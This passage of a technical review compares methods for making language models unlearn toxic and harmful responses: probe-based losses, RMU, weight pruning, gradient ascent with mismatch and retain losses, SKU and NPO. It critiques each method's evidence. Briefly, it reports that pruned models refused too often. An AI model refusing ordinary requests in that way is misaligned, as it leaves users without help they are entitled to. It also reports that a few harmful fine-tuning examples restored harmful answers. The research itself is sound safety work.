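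Their toxicity loss uses a specific direction instead of a random one. They trained a probe at each of several layers to distinguish toxic text from non-toxic text, which gave a toxicity direction $w_i$ for layer $i$. The forget term is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\, \sum_{i} \big( h_i(x) \cdot w_i \big)^2 \,\right]$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the hidden state of the last token at layer $i$. The term reaches zero when the hidden state is perpendicular to the toxicity direction at every chosen layer. They used nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. Their reason was that the direction turns as text passes through the model: in Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs of layers had toxicity directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5, although the late layers agreed more closely. A single direction would therefore miss much of what the probes detect.

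The knowledge loss barely reduced toxicity in their four models, and the toxicity loss reduced it more. To weigh forgetting against damage to general ability, they computed a combined score by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how little hazardous knowledge or toxicity remains, and the other measures how far the model's MMLU accuracy exceeds guessing. An untouched model scores around 0.3 because it has its full general ability and doesn't always produce toxic text or answer hazardous-knowledge questions correctly every time.

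| Model | Knowledge: original | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: new loss | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

### Does the comparison reveal a difference inside the model?

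Atil and colleagues conclude that the two targets need different losses because models represent them differently. The scores give this conclusion limited support, because the toxicity loss clearly helped Llama but raised the combined score by only 0.02 or 0.03 on the other three models.

The knowledge loss is also inconsistent at removing hazardous knowledge, its own task. It did well on Mistral and Olmo, but it barely helped on Qwen and scored 0.00 on Llama. The forgetting factor could fall to zero only if the model answered virtually every hazardous question correctly, so the zero score must mean that MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Since the loss can fail this badly on hazardous knowledge, its failure on toxicity is only weak evidence that toxicity is a different kind of target.

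A larger problem is that the two losses differ in several ways at once. The toxicity loss uses probes trained on human labels, while the knowledge loss pushes toward a random vector and uses no information about what makes the forget text hazardous. The toxicity loss might work better only because it has more supervision. It may also have an advantage in the evaluation, because the probe labels and the classifier that scored the outputs both come from TRuST, an earlier project by Atil and colleagues, so the probes and the classifier are likely to treat the same things as toxic.

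The number of layers also matters. When Atil and colleagues applied their toxicity loss to only one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed near its original level. RMU normally steers the hidden states of a single layer, so it may have done poorly because it targets so little of the network. It would help to test RMU on toxic text at nine layers and the probe-based loss on hazardous biology with labeled examples.

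The evidence about the turning of the toxicity direction has a similar gap. The turning would distinguish toxicity from knowledge only if it were absent or weaker for knowledge, and Atil and colleagues did not train matching probes for hazardous knowledge. Their training also did not always achieve its objective. In Olmo, the loss at the late layers rose sharply, and in Qwen it exceeded 80 at some late layers. The small reductions in toxicity in these two models therefore can't be due to hidden states becoming perpendicular to the toxicity direction at every chosen layer.

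An earlier experiment also showed that a loss built for knowledge can reduce toxicity. Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Split, Unlearn, Merge*, applied ordinary RMU to Zephyr-7B with toxic statements about demographic groups as the forget set. They used the settings that Li and colleagues had chosen for hazardous knowledge. Toxic completions fell from 20.48% to 14.61%, and average accuracy on ten general benchmarks did not fall. Splitting the forget set by demographic group, unlearning each part separately and merging the resulting models reduced toxic completions to 9.89%.

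This is an imperfect refutation because Kadhe and colleagues drew their forget set and test prompts from the same benchmark, which makes the task easier, and they could not find settings that made RMU work on Llama 2. A quite different method worked on both models. It fine-tunes a model on toxic text, then subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original model. This cut toxic completions to 5.65% on Zephyr and from 15.95% to 4.26% on Llama 2, without using probes or choosing layers. Together, the experiments suggest that results depend heavily on the model and the settings. That is a reason to try several losses, but it doesn't establish that the type of target decides which loss works.

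### The same method applied to both

A fairer test keeps the method fixed and changes only the target. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did this by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. For each weight $W$ they computed

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a harmful response. A strongly negative value indicates that the harmful response would become less likely without that weight. They took the weights that most supported harmful responses, left out any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and pruned the rest.

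Orgad and colleagues pruned about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights in three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, which sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. For the smallest model, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The models mostly kept their general abilities. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the pruned models refused too often. Weights identified using one type of harm, such as writing malware, also supported others, such as hate speech. The same procedure could not separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities.

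This is the most direct evidence that models organize a harmful behavior and factual knowledge differently. It is compatible with the widely spread shifts that Yang and colleagues found, because pruning identifies the weights a behavior depends on, whereas they measured what DPO changed. The behaviors also differ, since the pruning work studied answering harmful requests and Yang and colleagues studied continuing text in a toxic way.

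Some of this difference may come from alignment training, though, rather than from the two kinds of target. Orgad and colleagues found much less separation in models without alignment training. The separation emerged gradually across successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, especially after preference optimization. The test on factual knowledge was also broad, and a narrow subject such as enhancing viruses could be easier to separate. Orgad and colleagues caution that harmfulness may not be the only separable target.

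A behavior can be hard to remove even when it depends on a small, well-separated set of weights. The pruned models could still recognize a harmful request and explain its risks, and fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

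## How unlearning from harmful prompt-response pairs works

The developer collects prompts paired with harmful responses and trains the whole model to make those responses less likely. This is simpler than pruning or using probe-based losses, which require the developer to locate the behavior in the model. Yao, Xu and Liu turned this approach into a method for aligning large language models in 2023, but researchers had already been training models on examples of what not to write for several years.

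### Earlier training on bad examples

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They blamed the ordinary training loss and added a penalty for unwanted tokens:

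$$\ell_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\log\big(1 - P_\theta(c \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $c$ is a token the model should avoid, such as a word that has just appeared. The penalty shrinks to zero as the probability of $c$ does, so it has little effect once the token is unlikely. The full loss kept the ordinary term for the correct next token, which trained the model on what to write instead. They were trying to prevent dull text, but in the same year He and Glass used a related technique to stop dialogue models from giving malicious replies.

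Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) applied the word "unlearning" to toxicity in *Quark*. They had GPT-2 large continue a set of prompts, scored each continuation with Perspective, Google's toxicity-rating service, and sorted the continuations into five groups by score. Then they trained the model on all five groups, with a special token in front of each text to mark its group and a penalty for drifting from the original model. When they put the token for the least toxic group in front of a new prompt, the model produced civil text, which they scored and added to the training data for the next round. Training reduced the share of test prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 52.0% to 3.5%, and the text was nearly as fluent as before.

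Quark needs positive examples, which is why Yao and colleagues set it aside. The model generates these examples itself, so Quark needs a reliable scorer rather than people to write good replies.

Also in 2022, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, by Ilharco and colleagues, introduced the method of subtracting fine-tuning changes. Kadhe and colleagues later got their lowest toxicity scores with this method.

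### The forget set and the three losses

Yao and colleagues wanted a method that needed neither a scorer nor good answers to harmful prompts. They took their forget set from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of harmful questions with both harmful and harmless answers. They used only the harmful answers for unlearning, whether or not the model had been trained on them.

Each training step lowers a weighted sum of three losses:

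$$L = \epsilon_1 L_{\text{forget}} + \epsilon_2 L_{\text{mismatch}} + \epsilon_3 L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss is gradient ascent on the harmful responses,

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\sum_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(x,y;\theta),$$

where the minus sign makes training raise the ordinary loss $\ell$. Yao and colleagues computed $\ell$ only on the tokens of the response. Including the prompt worked much less well.

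The mismatch loss trains the model to give an irrelevant answer to each harmful prompt:

$$L_{\text{mismatch}} = \sum_{(x,\cdot)\in F} \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y' \in Y} \ell(x,y';\theta)$$

$Y$ is a set of responses to normal questions. A model can stop giving a harmful answer by losing that answer or by losing the ability to write coherent text. The responses in $Y$ are irrelevant to the harmful prompt but grammatical, so training on them should favor the first outcome.

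Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the mismatch loss. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the harmful response. A small ascent step of size $\eta$ raises that loss by about $\eta \|g\|^2$. When the model is almost certain of the harmful response, $g$ is close to zero, so ascent barely changes the model. The mismatch loss adds $-\eta\, g \cdot g'$ to the increase, where $g'$ is the gradient for the irrelevant response. This term shrinks in proportion to $\|g\|$ rather than $\|g\|^2$, so it can still have an effect when plain ascent has stalled. But it helps only if the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, which a randomly chosen response doesn't guarantee.

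The retain loss keeps the model close to the original, $\theta_0$, on normal questions:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \sum_{(x,y)\in R} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

In this direction, the divergence is large wherever the original model gives a token a high probability and the new model does not. The new model therefore has to remain able to give any answer the original might plausibly have given. Ordinary next-token training on normal answers preserved the original model's behavior less well.

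The retain set also has to share the forget set's format. The harmful pairs were questions and answers, so Yao and colleagues took their normal questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. If the retain set had been passages from novels, the model could have satisfied both losses by answering anything that looked like a question with nonsense, which would have scored well on harmfulness but made the model useless as an assistant.

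Matching the format removes that shortcut but leaves others, because the harmful questions still differ from TruthfulQA questions in topic and tone. Yao and colleagues relied on such a difference in a separate experiment on false answers, where they wrote that the model only needed to learn which kind of question not to answer. The three losses don't rule out the same solution for harmful questions.

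Yao and colleagues trained for about 1,000 batches of one or two pairs each, far more than seemed necessary from the loss alone. In a trial of plain gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, the loss on the harmful responses had passed 60 after about 200 batches, which corresponds to a probability of at most about $10^{-26}$ for the wording in the forget set. Yet the model still supplied an insult when a prompt asked for insults about someone's hair. Harmful answers stopped only after about 1,000 batches, so they advise continuing after the loss has shot up, for three to five times as many batches as it took to get there.

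### Where the lost probability goes

A small example shows why a huge loss on the forget set can coexist with harmful answers. Suppose a harmful prompt has only three possible continuations: the harmful response in the forget set, a harmful paraphrase of it, and a refusal. The model gives each one a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

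Suppose the harmful response has probability $p_1 = 0.60$ and the other two responses have probabilities 0.30 and 0.10. The loss on the harmful response is $-\log p_1$. Its derivative is $p_1 - 1$ with respect to the harmful response's logit and $p_i$ with respect to each other logit, which gives $(-0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)$. An ascent step of size 5 changes the logits by $-2.0$, $+1.5$ and $+0.5$. Multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of its logit's change gives 0.081, 1.345 and 0.165. Dividing these by their sum gives the new probabilities, and a second step repeats the calculation from there.

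| Continuation | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response | 0.60 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| Harmful paraphrase | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.997 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

The first step almost eliminates the targeted response, but the paraphrase gains nearly all the lost probability, so the chance of a harmful answer stays at 0.90. The step is large to make the effect easy to see. With a very small step, the paraphrase would still gain about 85% of the probability that the targeted response loses, because ascent raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability.

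The second step also lowers the probability of the refusal. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Ascent concentrates probability on the most likely remaining output, and the effect is stronger when the target is already unlikely. Long training on a response that the model has almost stopped giving can therefore do harm.

The outcome changes if the same step also lowers the loss on a target response, here the refusal, with equal weight. The $p_i$ terms cancel, the logits change by $-5$, $0$ and $+5$, and the refusal ends up with a probability of 0.98. I think this would be a better argument for the mismatch loss than either reason above if a developer actually wanted the irrelevant answers.

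In a real model, an ascent step changes parameters and not logits, and all responses share those parameters. For a small step on the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, the effect on another response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ is roughly

$$\Delta \log P_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If both responses depend on the parameters similarly, the product of the gradients is positive and $y'$ becomes less likely too. A paraphrase is similar to the original response, so the shared weights can lower its probability while the softmax raises it. Because the weights are shared, training on some harmful pairs can also affect responses to harmful prompts outside the forget set and damage answers to normal prompts.

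In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured which of these forces is stronger. They used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 1B unlearn TOFU's invented authors, and tracked the probability of alternative answers that had been likely, less likely or unlikely under the original model. The likely alternatives, which were closest in meaning to the original answer, became more probable at first, then less probable as continued ascent degraded the whole model. By the end, the model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always".

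*ReLearn* (2025) describes the same two phases for single tokens. The second most likely token first replaces the suppressed one, then further training suppresses that token too, until the probability is spread over random tokens. Both studies concern facts and private information, but the pattern fits what Yao and colleagues saw with harmful answers. After 200 batches, their model no longer produced the exact wording but still gave other harmful answers, and after 1,000 it produced mostly blanks.

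### What the unlearned models produced

Yao and colleagues tested three models without safety training: OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B. As a baseline, they fine-tuned each model on BookCorpus, a collection of books, to see whether ordinary further training would displace the harmful answers. Each harmful rate below comes from 200 prompts. The unseen prompts come from the test portion of PKU-SafeRLHF. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the replies to prompts from the forget set.

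| Model | Training | Harmful, forget set | Harmful, unseen | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | None | 47% | 53% | 0.787 |
| | Books | 34.5% | 34.5% | 0.582 |
| | Ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.118 |
| | Ascent and mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.832 |
| OPT-2.7B | None | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0.823 |
| | Books | 15% | 16% | 0.572 |
| | Ascent | 1.5% | 4% | 0.206 |
| | Ascent and mismatch | 3% | 4% | 0.275 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 54% | 51.5% | 0.355 |
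| | Books | 51% | 52.5% | 0.394 |
| | Ascent | 2% | 1% | 0.953 |
| | Ascent and mismatch | 1% | 3% | 0.240 |

Both versions include the retain loss. The rates of harmful responses are very low, and nearly as low on unseen prompts as on the forget set, so the effect extended beyond the particular questions used for unlearning. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models forgot the concept of harmful behavior. This claim is stronger than the results support, because the unseen prompts came from the same dataset and resembled the forget set in style and topic. Later work has tested harmful topics that the forget set left out.

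The table doesn't show whether the mismatch loss helps, because the runs with and without it also used different hyperparameters. For OPT-1.3B, the run with mismatch used a learning rate ten times lower than the run without it, which could by itself explain why more harmful answers remained. For Llama 2, the weight on the forget loss was 0.05 in one run and 2 in the other.

The replies are much less impressive than the harmful rates. The OPT models answered most harmful prompts with whitespace. After plain ascent, Llama 2 mostly repeated "texttt", a fragment of a text-formatting command. Yao and colleagues were open about this and counted nonsense as success. The sample replies in the published version look better because the researchers ran the output through a nonsense detector and replaced whatever it flagged with "I can't assist it."

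Yao and colleagues intended the diversity score to show whether replies were informative, but it is a poor guide. OPT-1.3B's score of 0.118 does reflect blank and repetitive replies. However, Llama 2 scored 0.953 after plain gradient ascent, far above the original model, while producing strings of "texttt". This is probably because such a string contains no spaces, so it counts as one distinct word. OPT-1.3B scored 0.832 with the mismatch loss, yet in their raw samples five of its seven replies to prompts from the forget set were blank. Another answered a question about whom to steal from with a remark about the size of the solar system.

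Some prompts in the harmful set were harmless. One asked how to reduce the risk of being hit by lightning. The original Llama 2 advised avoiding mountains and tall trees, while both unlearned versions produced nonsense. The harmful rate doesn't reflect this loss because it measures only how often responses are harmful.

The method can be changed to train the model to give a proper refusal. When Yao and colleagues replaced the irrelevant answers in the mismatch loss with the fixed sentence "I can't assist it.", OPT-1.3B gave harmful replies to 1% of the prompts in the forget set and 3% of unseen ones. This change takes almost no extra work, since nobody has to write a separate answer for each prompt. However, the model no longer learns only from bad examples, and the training becomes similar to ordinary refusal training.

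The harmful rates come from an automatic judge that had been trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the forget set. Yao and colleagues saw this as a reason to trust the judge, but a judge and a forget set drawn from the same data may share blind spots. The judge also hadn't learned to classify anything like blanks or formatting code. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) eases this concern by repeating the test with GPT-4 as the judge, guided by 21 labeled examples. GPT-4 found harmful replies to 57% of the forget-set prompts with the original Llama 2 7B and to 2% after gradient ascent.

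Liu, Dou and colleagues got much worse results on normal prompts than Yao and colleagues did. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, a model trained to rate answers scored replies to normal questions about as highly after unlearning as before, with the clearest decline for Llama 2 under plain ascent. But those questions came from TruthfulQA, the same source as the retain set, so they were the kind of question that training had protected. Liu, Dou and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when text is improbable or incoherent. On normal prompts, it rose from about 20 to more than 1,000 for Llama 2 7B with both plain ascent and the mismatch loss.

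Differences in settings, such as the weight on the retain loss, may explain some of this gap. *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined ascent with two retain losses on Llama 3 8B. Harmful replies fell from 79.18% to 5.46%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting normal text. Ascent can thus leave a model usable, but only within a range of settings that a developer has to find by trial and error.

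### Training the harm in before subtracting it

Liu, Dou and colleagues proposed a way around this instability, called SKU (selective knowledge negation unlearning). It builds on Ilharco and colleagues' subtraction. In the first stage, they deliberately make a copy of the model worse by training it to do three things:

- give the harmful response to each harmful prompt
- give harmful responses that belong to other prompts
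- depart from the original model's answers to normal prompts

If $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ is the resulting model, the second stage subtracts everything that it learned:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - (\theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta_0)$$

Subtracting one small training step on the harmful responses is exactly the same as taking a step of gradient ascent. Over many steps, the two differ because gradient ascent has no natural limit, while the amount subtracted in the second stage does. Once the copy reliably gives harmful answers, its loss is close to zero and its parameters stop changing much.

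The results for Llama 2 7B were as follows. Similarity measures how closely replies to normal prompts match those of the original model, with higher numbers meaning a closer match.

| Method | Harmful, forget set | Harmful, unseen | Perplexity, normal prompts | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 55% | 19.8 | 0.85 |
| Ascent | 2% | 1% | over 1,000 | −2.12 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 3.5% | 5% | over 1,000 | −2.00 |
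| Plain subtraction | 35% | 39% | 72.2 | −1.34 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.9 | −1.21 |

SKU was about as good as gradient ascent at stopping harmful replies, and it kept the model's text coherent. Its replies to normal prompts differed a good deal from the original model's, so "preserving utility" here means only that the answers stayed readable. Liu, Dou and colleagues tested only direct requests and left jailbreaks to future work.

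Most of SKU's advantage over plain subtraction came from training the copy on harmful responses that belonged to other prompts. Without those responses, the share of harmful replies rose from 3% to 28.5% on Llama 2 7B and from 3% to 34.5% on Llama 2 13B. Liu, Dou and colleagues attribute the increase to the narrower range of harmful behavior that a copy learns from matched pairs alone, since subtraction can remove only what the copy has learned.

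The case for training the copy to depart from the original on normal prompts is weaker. The rationale is that subtraction reverses the damage, but KL divergence from the original model is lowest at $\theta_0$ and rises about equally in opposite directions, at least for small changes. Subtracting such a change should therefore move the model about as far from the original as adding it would. This part of the training did lower perplexity from 30.5 to 24.9 and improve similarity slightly, so it seems to help a little, though perhaps not for the stated reason.

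### Later changes to the method

No single method has taken SKU's place. Researchers have instead changed the ascent loss in several ways. Pan and colleagues trace much of its instability to the fact that $-\log p$ has no upper limit, so training can always raise it further. They replace it with a loss that training lowers:

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = -\log\big(1 - (1-\epsilon)\,p\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the unwanted token and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Apart from $\epsilon$, this is the unlikelihood penalty from 2019. It stops lowering the token's probability once that probability is small, but it doesn't change which alternatives gain the lost probability. In the three-way example, a step of size 5 with the unlikelihood penalty would raise the paraphrase's probability to 0.92.

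When Pan and colleagues used the bounded loss alone, harmful replies fell to 3.38%, but the model became far worse at predicting normal text. They therefore calculated an update at each step that lowers the forget loss and both retain losses at once. With a plain weighted sum of the losses, about a fifth of the updates had increased the forget loss, and a similar share had increased the KL term. The new updates avoided these conflicts and reduced harmful replies to 3.45% with no loss of fluency.

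Another approach, used in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), adds safe answers to the loss, on the theory that they redirect training that would otherwise diverge. Li, Wang and colleagues address the paraphrases directly. They sample answers to which the model assigns high probability and add them to the forget set, so that training lowers the probability of these alternatives along with the original target. In their tests on TOFU, the likely alternatives no longer gained probability at any point in training.

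By 2025 the usual baselines had changed too. Li, Wang and colleagues compared their method with ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, NPO, two other refinements of ascent, and RMU, but not with SKU. Their benchmarks, TOFU, WMDP and MUSE (a test of memorized text and facts), all measure knowledge rather than harmful replies. On WMDP, ascent combined with retain training lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64% to 27%, close to guessing, but also lowered its MMLU score from 58% to 43%. Adding the model's own likely answers to the forget set gave 26% on biology and 54% on MMLU.

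## Whether it is a cheap substitute for preference alignment

Yao and colleagues offered unlearning as an alternative to RLHF for developers with little money. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Harmful examples cost less to collect than good responses.
2. Unlearning takes far less computation than RLHF.
3. Stopping bad output matters more than producing good output.
4. The unlearned model is at least as safe as one trained with RLHF.

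They did not make this argument for developers who want helpful answers. Even for the developers it does cover, the argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, mainly because preference training has become much cheaper.

### The comparison with RLHF

The evidence on computation and safety comes from one experiment with OPT-1.3B. Yao and colleagues ran the three usual stages of RLHF on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, training a reward model, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the language model to earn more reward. Unlearning took about 2% as long as all three stages together on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. The last column of the table below gives a separate reward model's scores for answers to normal questions.

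| Training | Harmful, forget set | Harmful, unseen | Diversity | Reward, normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% | 0.787 | −3.60 |
| SFT only | 34% | 38% | 0.801 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.868 | −3.21 |
| Ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.118 | −3.84 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.832 | −2.98 |
| Ascent and fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.864 | −3.26 |

Models trained with plain gradient ascent have lower harmful rates than those trained with RLHF, but they answer most harmful prompts with whitespace, so their diversity score is 0.118, compared with 0.868 for RLHF. A model that never replied would have a harmful rate of zero, so the lower rates can't show that gradient ascent aligned the model better.

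With the mismatch loss, the two methods perform about equally. Each rate comes from 200 prompts, so the gap between 4% and 6% is four replies, and the gap between 7.5% and 7% is one. Yao and colleagues claim "better alignment performance than RLHF" in their NeurIPS 2024 abstract, but in their slides for the same conference they call the performance "comparable", which fits the numbers better. The methods are comparable only in their harmful rates, though, since many of the mismatch model's replies were blank too.

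The experiment may also understate the compute unlearning needs relative to RLHF. RLHF ran with mostly default settings, while the settings for gradient ascent differed by model and variant. If a developer has to search for settings that work, fifty attempts at 2% of RLHF's compute would use as much as one RLHF run, although PPO needs tuning as well. Unlearning also used at most 2,000 harmful pairs (1,000 batches of two), so part of the saving may come from training on less data. On the other hand, RLHF had good responses to learn from and gradient ascent had none, which makes the low harmful rates after unlearning more impressive.

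The variant with the fixed refusal "I can't assist it" had the best result in the table. It matched plain ascent on harm, and its diversity was almost the same as RLHF's, though a short sentence with no repeated words scores well on diversity even if the model gives it every time.

Because the refusal is a positive example, this result doesn't show that negative examples are enough. *SIMU* (2025) also distinguishes methods that use only negative examples from those that add a target reply such as "I don't know". But one fixed sentence can't teach a model much. Someone who asks about methods of suicide needs a better reply than "I can't assist it", so the developer still needs examples of better replies.

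### What good and bad examples cost

Harmful examples are easy to get because a model without safety training will produce them on request. *Negative-Prompt-driven Alignment for Generative Language Model* (2024) automates this by giving the model prompts that elicit bad responses during training, then penalizing those responses. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (2024) starts from an ordinary fine-tuning dataset of good responses and has the model generate many bad ones. Adding more bad responses partly made up for a shortage of good ones, and the method outperformed DPO on standard preference data. Both methods still use some good responses, and the one with negative prompts also needs a reward model.

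The other half of the premise, that good responses are expensive, is much weaker now. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people were once the only source of good enough responses and reliable feedback, but that this changed as models improved. Model-written text is far cheaper, though Lambert says in the lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that it became useful for post-training only with models of about GPT-4's ability. The obstacle Yao and colleagues described was therefore real for small developers in 2023, but it soon shrank.

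AI feedback has similarly cut the cost of preference labels by having a model, instead of a person, judge which response is better. According to Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, human labels tend to be noisy but have little bias, while AI labels tend to be the reverse. Collecting more AI labels won't average out a bias that the judging model applies every time. Cheap positive examples may therefore be biased, but developers who can't afford human writers can now get them.

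### Whether stopping bad output is enough

Yao and colleagues defend their priorities by arguing that a user who gets one harmful answer may never trust the model again, even if it answered hundreds of other questions well. Those priorities are reasonable for the original OPT-1.3B, which gave harmful replies to about half of the harmful prompts.

But if blank replies are acceptable, a developer can get them with even less effort by running a classifier over the model's replies and withholding any that it flags. Yao and colleagues already had such a classifier, which they used to judge replies. A filter requires no training of the language model and affects normal answers only when it wrongly flags them. Unlearning has a clearer advantage when the developer releases the weights, provided that the change survives further training.

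*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) goes further and argues that negative feedback is better in principle, as well as needing fewer resources. Cheng argues that preferences depend on context and on one another. For example, the right amount of detail depends on what the reader already knows. No finite set of comparisons can capture all this, so models learn surface features that go with approval, such as agreeing with the user. Cheng argues that prohibitions, by contrast, are discrete, and people can check them one at a time. Each new prohibition rules out some responses without readmitting any, so after enough of them almost anything left should be acceptable.

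A blank reply breaks no rule against writing malware, inventing citations or leaking private data, and adding more such prohibitions would not rule it out. Cheng relies on the abilities a model gained in pretraining to produce sensible text within the rules, but gradient ascent damaged those abilities in Yao and colleagues' models. Many prohibitions are also less clear-cut than they look. Deciding whether a fight scene in a thriller counts as instructions for violence takes the same kind of contextual judgment as forming a preference.

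Cheng's best evidence comes from mathematics. Negative Sample Reinforcement, a 2025 method, penalizes wrong solutions without rewarding correct ones, yet it matches PPO on mathematics benchmarks. But in reinforcement learning the model keeps generating new solutions, so if a different wrong answer becomes more likely, training soon penalizes that one too. Unlearning from a fixed forget set lacks this correction, so a harmful paraphrase that isn't in the set can become more likely without being penalized.

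Cheng's other examples are weaker. Anthropic's Constitutional AI gives a model written principles, and Cheng counts it as negative feedback because most of the principles describe what to avoid. But the model uses them to revise its responses, and the revised responses serve as positive examples. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Cheng also cites, trains on desirable responses as well as undesirable ones. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and would reserve negative constraints for safety, accuracy and consistency. This proposal is more plausible, and experiments support part of it.

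### From DPO to NPO

The losses that researchers use for preference alignment and for unlearning are closely related. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$r(y) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

be its current probability divided by its probability under the original model. DPO trains on a preferred response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, with the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log r(y_w) - \beta \log r(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

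Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant.

A forget set contains only worse responses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, therefore deleted the term for $y_w$ and doubled the loss, which gives NPO:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big]$$

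Deleting the term has the same effect as setting $r(y_w) = 1$, so NPO is DPO with an imaginary preferred response whose probability never changes.

The gradient shows how NPO differs from gradient ascent:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{r^\beta + 1}\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Ascent has the same gradient without the fraction. The fraction equals 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks as the response becomes less likely. How quickly it shrinks depends on $\beta$:

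| Ratio $r$ | Weight, $\beta = 1$ | Weight, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| $10^{-10}$ | below 0.001 | 0.18 |

With $\beta = 1$, the updates shrink soon after the response starts to become unlikely. With $\beta = 0.1$, they stay close to ordinary gradient ascent for much longer, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Because $r$ covers the whole response, it reaches $10^{-10}$ on a 100-token response when the probability of each token drops by an average of only about 21%. A small $\beta$ can therefore still limit the updates on long responses.

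Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. They also compared the methods on TOFU using Llama 2 7B. When the models had to forget 10% of the invented authors, only NPO with a retain loss passed the benchmark's statistical comparison with the retrained model while largely preserving general ability. When they had to forget 1%, ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then rapidly got worse.

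Yao and colleagues advise continuing gradient ascent long after the loss has shot up because they wanted harmful replies to stop, and long training achieves that even if the model produces blanks. Zhang and colleagues instead wanted the model to behave as if it had never seen the data, so they counted blanks as a failure.

However, NPO doesn't control where the lost probability goes. For any single example, its update has the same direction as gradient ascent's and differs only in size. The first step is identical, so it can raise the probability of a harmful paraphrase just as much. NPO omits the DPO term that would have moved some of that probability toward a better reply.

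### Alignment from negative examples

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested whether human labels for bad responses are enough. They left out the good responses more because of noise than cost. In preference datasets, the preferred response was often only slightly less harmful than the rejected one, and some preferred responses were toxic. Duan and colleagues point out that DPO then teaches the model to produce toxic text.

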